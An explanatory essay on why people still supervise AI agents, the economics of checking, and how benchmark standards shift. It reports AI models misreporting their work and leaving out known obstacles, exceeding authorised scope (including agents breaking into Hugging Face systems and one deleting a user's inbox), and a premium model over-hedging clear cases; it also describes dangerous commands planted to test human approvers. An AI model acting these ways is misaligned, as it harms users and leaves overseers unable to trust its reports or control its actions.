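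The choice of 80% also affects how fast agents seem to be improving. OpenAI's November figures allow a rough check. Suppose the two- to four-hour tasks behave like tasks of 2 hours 50 minutes, the four- to eight-hour tasks behave like tasks twice as long, and METR's formula describes how success falls with length. The published success rates then imply these horizons:

| | March | October | Growth |
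|---|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4 hour tasks | 23% | 46% | |
| Success on 4–8 hour tasks | 13% | 35% | |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 15 minutes | 2.6-fold |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes | 1.3-fold |

The 50% horizon doubles about every five months, close to the four months that Newsroom America gives for METR's original chart, but the 80% horizon hardly changes. These estimates are crude because each month has only two success rates, and both 80% horizons lie far below the shortest task in the data. Rounding alone could put March's 80% horizon anywhere from 9 to 17 minutes. Even with the most favourable rounding, the 80% horizon would grow less than 2.3-fold in seven months, compared with 3.4-fold if it doubled every four months.

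Naam therefore seems right that progress on OpenAI's tasks has been slow at 80% reliability, but the same data show fast progress at 50%. Agents are completing many more long tasks while apparently still failing a fair number of short ones. This pattern would appear if agents had a lasting weakness with unstated context, or if researchers stopped delegating the simplest short jobs and gave agents the awkward ones instead.

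Whether the gap is growing matters more for forecasts than its present size. Naam acknowledges that exponential progress would close a hundredfold gap in about seven doublings. A 33-fold gap would take about five, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. If the gap stays the same size, real work lags the benchmarks by less than two years. The lag grows if the gap does, and benchmark trends then become a poor guide to when people can stop supervising a given kind of work. Four months of data from one company, with a changing mix of tasks, aren't enough to show which will happen.

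AI companies are also unusual workplaces, full of programmers who know what agents can do. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, gave leading systems an exam made up of assignments from working professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Fail 3 Out of 4 Real Job Tasks* reports that agents completed about one in four. Yiyou Sun, one of the exam's core authors, said the team built it to check predictions that agents would surpass people in almost all jobs between 2026 and 2027. The result counts against the claim that agents can already replace most professionals. To test the rest of the prediction, the researchers would have to give later models the same assignments.

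### Tasks that only people can judge

Work is hardest to test when even experts can only estimate its quality. METR's November update includes two such assignments, designing AI evaluations and grading philosophical arguments, and models did poorly at both. METR staff found none of the designs useful, but Newsroom America reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 now reach what METR calls "borderline above the bar" on evaluation design, compared with "clearly below the bar" a year ago. The two findings are compatible if a design can be competent but still not one METR would want to use.

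The improvement suggests that progress is reaching work that no program can check, but the evidence is weak because the scale is coarse and the verdict depends on what a few specialists want. Small samples also make such results hard to interpret in either direction. If reviewers read 20 designs and find none useful, the true share of useful designs could still be as high as 14%. A program could score thousands of attempts and narrow that range, but it can't judge whether an evaluation is worth running.

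In the update's title, Kinniment and colleagues say that capabilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. Matt Putz, who contributed to the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote the Princeton reliability study, welcomed the more creative evaluations and told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

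A comparison with people would also make the design result easier to interpret, because researchers reject some of their human colleagues' evaluation designs too. If METR's staff turned down most designs by capable outsiders, a model's failure would mainly reflect how demanding the assignment is, whereas if they accepted half, it would suggest a real gap in judgement. The philosophical arguments are more informative on this point because people graded them as well.

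OpenAI's researchers told the company about a similar weakness in their daily work with agents, which lack "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, and sometimes produce low-quality work that needs close review before anyone uses it on a larger scale. Infobae also reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the company's latest internal model to having both a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An agent can therefore be more useful than a human assistant even when its user doesn't trust its judgement.

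Researchers in most areas credited people with all the main ideas behind OpenAI's two latest models, GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November. Researchers in pre-training, the first and broadest stage of a model's training, said the same of GPT-6 Astra, but they described developing ideas for GPT-6.2 Astra in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One credited Codex with key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change.

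These are a few employees' recollections of their own company's product, and people may disagree about who deserves credit for an idea that came up in conversation. The recollections still suggest that the division between what people judge and what agents do is changing in at least one area. One researcher who believed that people still had better ideas had no confidence that this advantage would last.

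## Why people supervise work a model could do alone

OpenAI's researchers review their agents' work partly because they keep finding faults in it, but people also supervise work that is usually fine. Programmers reviewed one another's code long before AI wrote any of it. They do this through pull requests, proposed changes that a colleague can inspect before they become part of the program. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined pull requests in public AI projects. Someone other than the author had reviewed about 80% of those with no trace of AI. The rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but the gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

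Some of the first group may contain AI code that left no trace. Still, a review rate of 80% is weak evidence that programmers can't program, and supervision is equally weak evidence that a model can't do a task unless we know why people are supervising it.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple rule says when it pays to check a result:

p × L × c > k

Here p is the probability that the result is wrong, L is the loss if the error goes through, c is the probability that a check catches the error, and k is the cost of checking. The left side is the expected loss that a check prevents.

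Suppose an assistant succeeds 99% of the time at both filing receipts and paying suppliers. A misfiled receipt costs its user $10 and a wrong payment costs her $10,000. A check on either task takes $1 worth of her time and catches 80% of errors.

| | Filing a receipt | Paying a supplier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of error | 1% | 1% |
| Loss from an error | $10 | $10,000 |
| Expected saving from a check | $0.08 | $80 |
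| Cost of a check | $1 | $1 |
| Worth checking? | No | Yes |

She should check every payment but not the receipts, although the model is equally reliable at both. Checking payments would stop being worthwhile only if the model made fewer than one mistake in 8,000 payments.

A better model can therefore get more supervision than a worse one. Suppose her previous assistant succeeded only 95% of the time, so she let it file receipts but not pay anyone. Checking a receipt would have cost $1 and saved her 40 cents on average, so she didn't check any. She lets the new assistant make payments and checks every one, so she supervises more than before even though the error rate has fallen by four fifths.

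The rule assumes that she knows the error rate. She doesn't know it yet when she starts using a new model, and she also learns from her early checks how far to trust it. What she learns can justify checking for a while even when the expected saving is less than the cost.

### Reasons to keep a person involved

The rule directly includes errors and high stakes, but people have other reasons to stay involved, and a more accurate model would remove only some of those reasons.

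| Reason | Example | What would end the supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | The assistant often misreads receipts | A more accurate model |
| High stakes | One wrong payment costs $10,000 | A far more accurate model, or payments that can be reversed |
| Legal responsibility | A director has to sign the accounts | A change in the law |
| Missing permissions | The agent has no password for the bank | Access |
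| Habit | The software asks for approval by default | A different setting |
| Doubt about obedience | The agent may go beyond its instructions | Evidence that it stays within them |

Responsibility matters most where someone has to explain a decision afterwards. In *Why the most advanced AI models are not always the best choice*, a World Economic Forum article, Teo reports that finance leaders wanted AI to assist their organisations, not to run them. The system Teo helped build for them logs each step of its reasoning for auditors and passes unresolved cases to a person with a recommended action. Auditors would need the log even if the model were perfect, because they have to be able to see that a payment was correct.

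Missing permissions are common even in programming, where agents have more access than they do on most websites. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined why Claude Code, the company's coding agent, pauses during tasks. In 12% of cases it needed a password or other access. In 35% it offered the user a choice between approaches, and in 13% it asked the user to clarify a vague request.

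Users interrupted Claude for reasons besides errors, as with the interventions at OpenAI. The most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Claude being slow, stuck or doing too much accounted for another 17%, and users changing their minds about what they wanted accounted for 5%. Claude itself sorted the reasons, so the percentages are rough.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

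As a model becomes more capable, people can become less sure that it will obey them. In late September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. People had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially in handling tasks without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra*). In internal tests, the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, according to Rai (2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). It sometimes misreported what it had done and tended to go beyond its authorised task without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either staying within its authority or reporting its work.

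Under the rule for checking, both faults make supervision more valuable, even when the agent is highly skilled. An agent that goes beyond its task can do damage wherever it has access, which raises the possible loss. If its reports are inaccurate, a user who checks by reading them will catch fewer errors, so she has to inspect the work itself, which takes more effort.

Whether the need for supervision counts as a limit on capability depends on how the task is defined. A model may be fully capable of producing a spreadsheet, but if the task includes using only the files it has permission to open, a model that opens others has failed. Many tests miss this failure because they check only the spreadsheet.

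OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November after spending nearly two months on stronger safeguards, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The safety document published with it, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), has a section on "blocker deception". According to the card's overview, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model does about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most tests of whether it behaves as intended, but is more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reports on its work. The comparison is with the last released model, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI improved on the one it shelved. Users of GPT-6.2 Astra still have reason to check its work instead of relying on its summary.

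### How supervision changes with experience

Until August 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting. Anthropic's February study found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved every action automatically in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude's work on about 9% of their instructions, compared with 5% for new users.

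Experienced users approve fewer of an agent's steps than new users do, but they interrupt it more often. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how they supervise. New users approve each step, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Experienced users may also bring it harder tasks, which need more human input. Supervision would appear to fall with experience if measured by approvals, and to rise if measured by interruptions.

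Among customers who build their own products on Anthropic's models, people were involved in 87% of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on highly complex ones. If people supervised mainly because models lacked ability, we would expect them to be more involved in harder tasks. The difference may arise because approving every step is impractical when a task has hundreds of them, and because complex tasks come from more experienced users. Both figures are probably too high, since the classifier used to measure human involvement sometimes recorded it where there was none.

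Anthropic also reports a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. Its evidence is that the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026 without jumping when new models came out, which suggests that growing trust and product changes played a part. The Decoder notes that OpenAI and Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, make similar arguments. All three companies gain if customers delegate more. Long turns show how much autonomy some users allow, but a user who stops an agent after ten minutes may know her project better than Anthropic does.

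Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Better models are a likely cause, but employees also had four more months of practice and weren't repeating the same tasks.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. People have to decide what they want, so the 70% figure isn't evidence that Claude plans badly.

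People who knew the subject could also delegate more. Claude took about 12 actions for each instruction from an expert, compared with five for a novice. Sessions rated as expert were about twice as likely to end in success confirmed by evidence such as passing tests. Both groups used the same family of models, so part of the supervision novices do results from the instructions they give. The difference held when Anthropic compared sessions with the same kind of work and similar value. However, an AI judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts, and a session that goes well may make its user look more expert.

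### Checks that catch very little

People can keep doing a check out of habit after it has stopped being very useful. Users of Claude Code approve 97% of its requests for permission, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. To test whether they are, Anthropic had a research firm run an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the researchers replaced the text of one request with a clearly dangerous command.

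The testers rejected the commands only 13.6% of the time. Their rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers had rejected only six of the 116 commands it let through, so a person approving each action after the automated check would have caught about 5% of them.

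These results show how much the value of a check depends on its chance of catching an error. Suppose that one command in 10,000 would do $5,000 of damage, an average of 50 cents per command. A person who catches 13.6% of the damaging commands saves about 7 cents per command, a tired person who catches 5% saves 2.5 cents, and the automated check would save about 44 cents. If reading each command takes 10 cents' worth of a person's attention, neither human check is worth making.

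Testers working on a stranger's code had little to lose, so developers protecting their own projects might do better. Anthropic designed the automated check and benefits when models work unattended for longer. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that endless confirmation requests don't produce safe behaviour, but points out that the automated check still missed 11% of the dangerous commands. Anthropic itself advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

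Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its individual and team plans from 14 August. In October, it announced that it would do the same in most of its Claude apps. People on those plans will approve far fewer actions, even when they use the same model as before.

Users are much more selective about plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude presents for approval. A plan is easier to judge than a long series of commands, and correcting it early can save hours. Some of the rejected plans were no doubt competent proposals for something the user didn't want, so the 39% isn't an error rate either.

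### Twice the code and less review

People may also check less because they lack time. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, by which time AI was writing about 90% of them.

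The number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them rose only 1.5-fold, so there were about twice as many per reviewer. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. Reviewers also commented on a smaller share of pull requests, down from about 39% to 21%, and still approved about half without comment.

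The share of pull requests that people reviewed had fallen from 89% to 68%, but there were 3.1 times as many pull requests, so people were reviewing about 2.4 times as many as before. The lower share suggests that AI needs less supervision over time, though a manager who saw only the reviewers' workload might conclude that it needs more.

Neither number is strong evidence about the quality of the code. Under the rule for checking, an overloaded reviewer may skip a check even if the risk of error hasn't changed, because each review delays another. He et al. found no rise in the share of changes that developers later reversed, and no sign that AI-written changes led to more bug fixes soon afterwards. These findings are evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't cover service failures or code that will be hard to maintain. The automated reviewers may also have caught some of the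 errors that people used to catch.

### The expensive model that needed more help

A more capable model may also pass work to people more often. For a master's project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Teo and a co-author tested four combinations of models on 44 supplier invoices containing errors. The system was supposed to resolve each error or pass it to a person.

| Combination of models | Invoices resolved without human help |
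|---|---|
| Premium | 91% |
| Budget | 95% |
| Mid-tier | 100% |

The premium combination left four invoices for people and the mid-tier one left none. If the two were equally good, all four differences would favour the same one by chance one time in eight. Teo acknowledges that 44 invoices are too few for a ranking. The people who ran the test had also built the system, for a company that didn't want to be named, and the article doesn't identify the models.

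The models failed only at spotting duplicate invoices, which required them to weigh five competing rules. Teo reports that the premium model hedged on borderline cases that a simpler one just flagged. The errors in the test were clear-cut, so caution only added work for people. On ambiguous invoices, asking a person might have been the right decision.

Before the new system, one of the same company's regional divisions processed 97% of its invoices without human help and another only 67%. Teo attributes the gap to factors such as inconsistent tax rules and suppliers with several bank accounts. The same model, with the same ability, could therefore need more supervision in one division than in the other.

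### What users may know that tests miss

Users who keep paying for an expensive check may know about errors that don't appear in tests. The cost of the check and the share of errors it catches indicate how high they must believe the error rate is. Suppose a firm spends $5 checking each $100 expense claim, and its reviewers catch 80% of errors. The check saves money only if the model gets more than one claim in 16 wrong (5 ÷ (100 × 0.8) = 6.25%). If the model's error rate on a benchmark is 1%, either the firm is wasting money or its claims are harder than those in the benchmark.

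*AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, tried out an agent on a test inbox for weeks without trouble. When she moved it to her real inbox, it lost her original instruction to ask before acting and deleted everything. A test on the practice inbox would have given the agent a good score. Anyone who has lost an inbox this way will supervise the next agent closely, even if it does well on a benchmark.

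How much we can learn about a model from people's continued supervision depends on how they check its work. Users who reject 39% of plans or write detailed comments on code are responding to something in the work. But we can learn almost nothing about the model from the fact that users keep reviewing its requests if they approve 97% of them and miss most of the dangerous ones.

People may also supervise an agent closely because its mistakes would do serious harm, even when they have measured its error rate correctly. Goldman quotes Avinash Vootkuri, a data scientist at a large retailer, who says that most business agents "absolutely require a babysitter". In his field, cybersecurity, a mistake either blocks paying customers or lets an attacker in.

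### Measures that would help

Counting corrections would be more informative than counting hours of supervision, but only if the tasks stayed the same. When researchers run successive models on a fixed set of everyday tasks, they could also have people correct each result until it is usable. They would record how many corrections each task needed, how long those took and why a person stepped in, counting a missing password separately from a mistake the person had to repair. OpenAI and Anthropic have published intervention rates, but their employees' tasks changed from month to month.

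Corrections can also fall because reviewers become less careful. The share of results they correct is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors they catch. Suppose reviewers corrected 8% of results last year and 4% this year. If they caught 80% of errors in both years, the model's error rate halved from 10% to 5%. If they caught 80% last year but only 40% this year because they were busier, the error rate stayed at 10%.

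Planting known errors among the results, as in Anthropic's experiment, would show how many the reviewers catch. Mixing in work by people, without labelling it as theirs, would show how much correction is normal for the task. A company that no longer reviews every result could still inspect a random sample thoroughly to find out which errors are getting through.

If corrections per task levelled off over several generations of models while reviewers kept catching the planted errors, that would be good evidence of a capability ceiling. If corrections fell almost to zero and people still read every result, they would have to be doing so for some reason other than errors on those tasks, such as the stakes, their legal responsibility or habit.

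## How the standard of success moves

A fixed set of everyday tasks would show whether models still need correcting, but people rarely keep a standard fixed for long. Many people stop counting a skill as intelligence once a machine has it. Test-makers retire tests that the models pass, and developers choose the conditions under which they report their results. Some of these changes are reasonable, but others only let people put off accepting an unwelcome conclusion.

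### The "AI effect"

People who complain about shifting standards often quote the saying "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet" and attribute it to the computer scientist Larry Tesler. In *CV*, an online account of his adages and coinages, Tesler wrote that he actually said, in about 1970, "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He had in mind people who define humanity partly by its supposedly unique intelligence. For them, anything a machine or an animal can do must be something other than intelligence.

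The popular version is about which programs people call AI, and is closer to an observation by Pamela McCorduck, a historian of AI. According to the encyclopedia article *AI effect*, she thought it an "odd paradox" that successful AI systems become part of other fields, leaving AI researchers with the unsolved problems.

Chess is the usual example. People long took skill at chess as a sign of intelligence. After IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, many decided that this skill was only computation.

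An office worker whose software transcribes every meeting correctly can soon come to think of transcription as a software feature, and of "AI" as the program that gets the invoices wrong. She may complain about AI as much as she did two years ago, although it now does far more of her work. The AI effect would explain why she still complains, but not why she still supervises the program, since she has to correct the invoices whatever she calls it.

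### When a change of standard is justified

After Deep Blue's win in 1997, anyone who had believed that chess required general intelligence had to conclude either that Deep Blue was generally intelligent or that chess was a poor test. The second conclusion was reasonable, because a person who plays chess well can also hold a conversation and learn a new job, while Deep Blue could only play chess. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure. Deep Blue's win was evidence that chess had little of it as a test of general intelligence in machines.

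Changing the standard is justified if the old test turns out to be a poor measure of what people wanted to know, but suspect if the only new fact is that a machine passed. A test may be a poor measure because its questions are faulty, because the models saw the answers in training, or because a machine can pass without the abilities the test was supposed to indicate.

A critic has moved the standard only if they first stated the new requirement after the machine passed the old one. It also matters whether the critic would ask the same of a person. If one mistake in a thousand were enough to show that an assistant isn't intelligent, no person would be intelligent either. A user may still demand fewer mistakes than that before she stops checking payments, because she is judging the risk of an error rather than the assistant's intelligence.

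### Exams built from failures

Test-makers can keep early scores low through their choice of questions. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) created *Humanity's Last Exam* to replace saturated academic tests such as MMLU. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed to the exam's 2,500 questions. One question asks how many paired tendons a particular bone in a hummingbird supports.

Contributors had to try each question on several leading models first. The organisers sent a question to human reviewers only if the models failed to answer it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions. A $500,000 prize pool gave contributors a strong reason to find questions the models couldn't answer.

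The first published scores on Humanity's Last Exam ranged from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini, which was tested only on the text questions. Phan and colleagues call the low scores "partially by design". They attribute the few correct answers to the models' inconsistency, since a model that failed a question during selection might answer it correctly on another try. They also warn that small gains near zero are weak evidence of progress.

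The scores show that experts could still find thousands of questions that models couldn't answer, but they don't measure how models would do on a typical expert question. The selection records give a rough idea, since only about 19% of the attempts produced a question the models couldn't answer, even though the contributors were trying to write such questions. Some attempts were probably revisions of the same question, so the share of distinct questions the models couldn't answer could be higher.

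Phan and colleagues expected scores on their exam to rise quickly and thought it plausible that models would exceed 50% by the end of 2025. Because the exam has a fixed set of questions, anyone can follow that rise. Results are harder to interpret when a test's questions change. Google says that its contest for new everyday questions, which closes on 15 December, will help keep Humanity's First Exam up to date. A test updated this way can keep showing failures indefinitely, even if they become much rarer.

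Suppose the first of four models fails 20% of everyday questions, and each successor fixes half of the previous model's failures without adding new ones. For each model, test-makers write a new exam from 100 questions it gets wrong.

| Model | Failure rate on everyday questions | Score on its own new exam | Score on the first exam | Questions tried to find 100 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20% | 0% | 0% | 500 |
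| Second | 10% | 0% | 50% | 1,000 |
| Third | 5% | 0% | 75% | 2,000 |
| Fourth | 2.5% | 0% | 87.5% | 4,000 |

The fourth model fails an eighth as often as the first, yet each scores zero on a new exam built from its own failures. Real scores would be somewhat higher, because models answer inconsistently, but they would still start low on each new exam. With enough people looking, test-makers could find 100 failures even in a model that failed one question in 10,000.

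Google could avoid this problem by keeping the questions from each round separate and testing every new model on the earlier questions. It could also publish how many questions contributors had to try for each one it accepted. That number would be less reliable, since contributors learn where models are weak and share what they find, but a large rise would be hard to explain unless the models had improved.

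### The three versions of ARC-AGI

The ARC-AGI tests show how a series can keep getting harder for good reasons. The ARC Prize Foundation designs them to be "easy for humans, hard for AI", according to its technical report *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). They are meant to measure what still separates current AI from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the foundation defines as AI that can learn everything people can learn and needs no more experience than they do to learn it. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) calls this gap "definitionally a moving target".

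ARC-AGI-1, a 2019 benchmark, shows the solver a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid. Scores stayed below 20% for five years, according to the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026). A 2024 contest offered $600,000 for a score above 85%. More than 1,430 teams entered, and the best reached 55.5%.

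ARC-AGI-2 followed in 2025 with puzzles that combine several rules. The best competition entry that year scored 24%, under limits on computing power that commercial models don't face. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports that both versions were effectively saturated by March 2026, and largely credits the software that people had built around the models.

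The first two versions of ARC-AGI give the solver all the information it needs. ARC-AGI-3 uses simple games with no instructions or stated objective, so the player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan how to reach it. When ARC-AGI-3 launched on 25 March, ARC Prize (2026) announced that humans scored 100% and frontier AI 0.26%. Within six months, GPT-6 Astra came close to finishing the test.

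| Version | Introduced | What the solver has to do | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | Infer a rule from examples | Below 20% until 2024 | Effectively saturated by March 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Combine several rules | 24% in the 2025 competition | Effectively saturated by March 2026 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Discover the rules and goal of a game | 0.26% | 62.7% or 99.9% in September 2026, depending on the harness |

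For five years ARC-AGI-1 met the strict definition of a capability ceiling. People could solve the puzzles easily, so the models' failures looked like a limit on a basic ability. Models then got past that ceiling. A plateau on a task people find simple can therefore last for years without being permanent, although the prize money also brought many more people to work on the problem.

The move to ARC-AGI-3 looks justified. Finding out what a task requires is a real ability that the older puzzles didn't test. The foundation previewed the games in July 2025, before the 24% result on ARC-AGI-2, so the new requirement wasn't a response to a machine passing the old one.

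ARC Prize says in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that it is exploring how to evaluate open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI. Testing these next would be a bigger change than the earlier ones, because neither is easy for most people. A test of either could be useful, but failing it, unlike failing the first three versions of ARC-AGI, wouldn't show that a machine lacks an ability that ordinary people have.

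The human score on ARC-AGI-3 also depends on which people are counted. The foundation tested about 500 members of the public and set the baseline for each level at the median number of actions among those who finished it. People can solve every game, though some people fail at some of them. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the foundation's records that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. A model that scores 50% could therefore be well below the human baseline but slightly above the average tester.

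### Tests with faulty questions

The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5% at its launch in July 2025 to 98% for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. OpenAI considers the test saturated. The later score is for a corrected version. Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, released that version in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Replacing faulty problems was justified, and errors on that scale can't explain such a large rise.

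Faulty questions can also produce a false ceiling, as they did on MMLU. In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. At least 82 of them (59.4%), or about one in six of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training, which would raise their scores. Both findings justify dropping the benchmark, regardless of which models had done well on it.

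### Choosing the harness

Developers also move the standard of success. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 differ because the same model was run in two harnesses. ARC Prize's Standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses features built by the model's developer. For Astra, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of cutting them off.

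| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra did better in the second harness with no extra reasoning than in the first with the maximum. Changing the harness can greatly change other models' results too. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a harness built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

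OpenAI has a reasonable case for its settings. In July, it found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record grew too long, so the model had to work out the game again each turn. When OpenAI turned on the two settings it uses in its own products, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The higher score is therefore a better guide to what customers will get.

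ARC Prize defends its own harness by arguing that it treats all developers alike and that a future AGI should be able to manage with it. It now publishes results from both harnesses. The two measure different things, so a user who wants to know how much to check should look at the result from the harness closest to the product she uses.

OpenAI began arguing for these settings after one of its models scored badly, which is a reason for caution. But it identified a specific fault in the old arrangement and published its case five weeks before Astra's result, so the change meets the test for being justified.

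Scores from different harnesses are not directly comparable. TNW points out that many reports, including its own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is the fair comparison. Progress was still very fast by that measure, but the mixed comparison made the older model look much worse than it was.

OpenAI also changed five figures in its launch post after publishing it, TNW reports, citing Fortune. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back to 4.2%. Most of the changes favoured Astra, though two raised the scores of Anthropic models. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy use "benchmaxxing" to mean re-running evaluations under different conditions until the number improves. Vincent Sunn Chen of the data company Snorkel AI gave Fortune a more innocent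 explanation: scores often shift in the last hours before a launch as the settings and grading change. He suggested that companies state what changed whenever they revise a figure.

### Milestones that developers define

A developer that writes its own test also decides what counts as passing. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would exceed its authorised scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did.

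The incident had exposed an important weakness, so adding the test was justified. The 0% result is harder to interpret because OpenAI knew which failure it was looking for while preparing the model. The next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, tended to exceed its authority in internal tests, so a good result for one model did not guarantee a good result for its successor.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, posted "AGI has arrived" after Astra's launch on 3 September. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* reports that he went on to mention 400,000 graphics processors about to come online. Nvidia sells those processors, so he had a commercial interest in the claim. Reports differ on OpenAI's own position. TNW describes the company as declaring the AGI era, while Entrepreneur says it stopped short of calling Astra AGI.

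The evidence for Huang's view is stronger than his stake in it might suggest. Astra nearly finished a test meant to expose what AI still lacked. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines.

ARC Prize nevertheless says that it is "not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and don't represent the complexity of the real world. The foundation didn't change its standard after Astra passed. It had already said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The Decoder reported when the preview came out that the team had written of the gap between people and AI, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI", but that sentence makes closing the gap a requirement for AGI, not proof of it.

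Another objection, from Manolo Remiddi, quoted in Entrepreneur, is harder to defend. He says that AGI is "the point where you can trust the output without checking". Many people would fail that standard. Programmers review most of one another's code, and nobody concludes that the author lacks general intelligence. Remiddi's standard works for deciding when to stop supervising a particular kind of work, but it's a poor definition of intelligence, whether or not he held it before Astra.

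### Whether AI already has human-level intelligence

The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and three colleagues made a similar claim in February 2026, well before Astra, in a Nature comment titled *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (Chen, Belkin et al., 2026). They answered yes, starting from an informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and should judge machines the same way.

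Chen and colleagues use three levels of evidence, according to Erika Johnson, writing for the University of California. The first is ordinary conversation, the second is expert performance, such as a gold medal in an olympiad, and the third is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues think current models reach the first two levels and few people reach the third. In a 2025 Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass as a person in a text conversation, judges took GPT-4.5 for a human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

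Chen and colleagues say that critics ask more of machines than of people. They point out that people have false memories, much as models make things up. They also argue that needing far more data than a child does not make a model less capable, just as a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is no worse than one who took a year. *Does AI Already Have Human Level Intelligence?* (2026), a reader's notes on their comment, quotes its complaint about "hypotheses that retreat before each new success". If critics always predict failure just beyond what machines have achieved, no result can count against them.

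In *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reply that Chen and colleagues are the ones who have changed the standard. They say that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and cite Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's 2007 formal definition of intelligence. In their view, current models do well on tests but remain brittle outside them, and depend on people to formulate tasks, evaluate results and correct mistakes.

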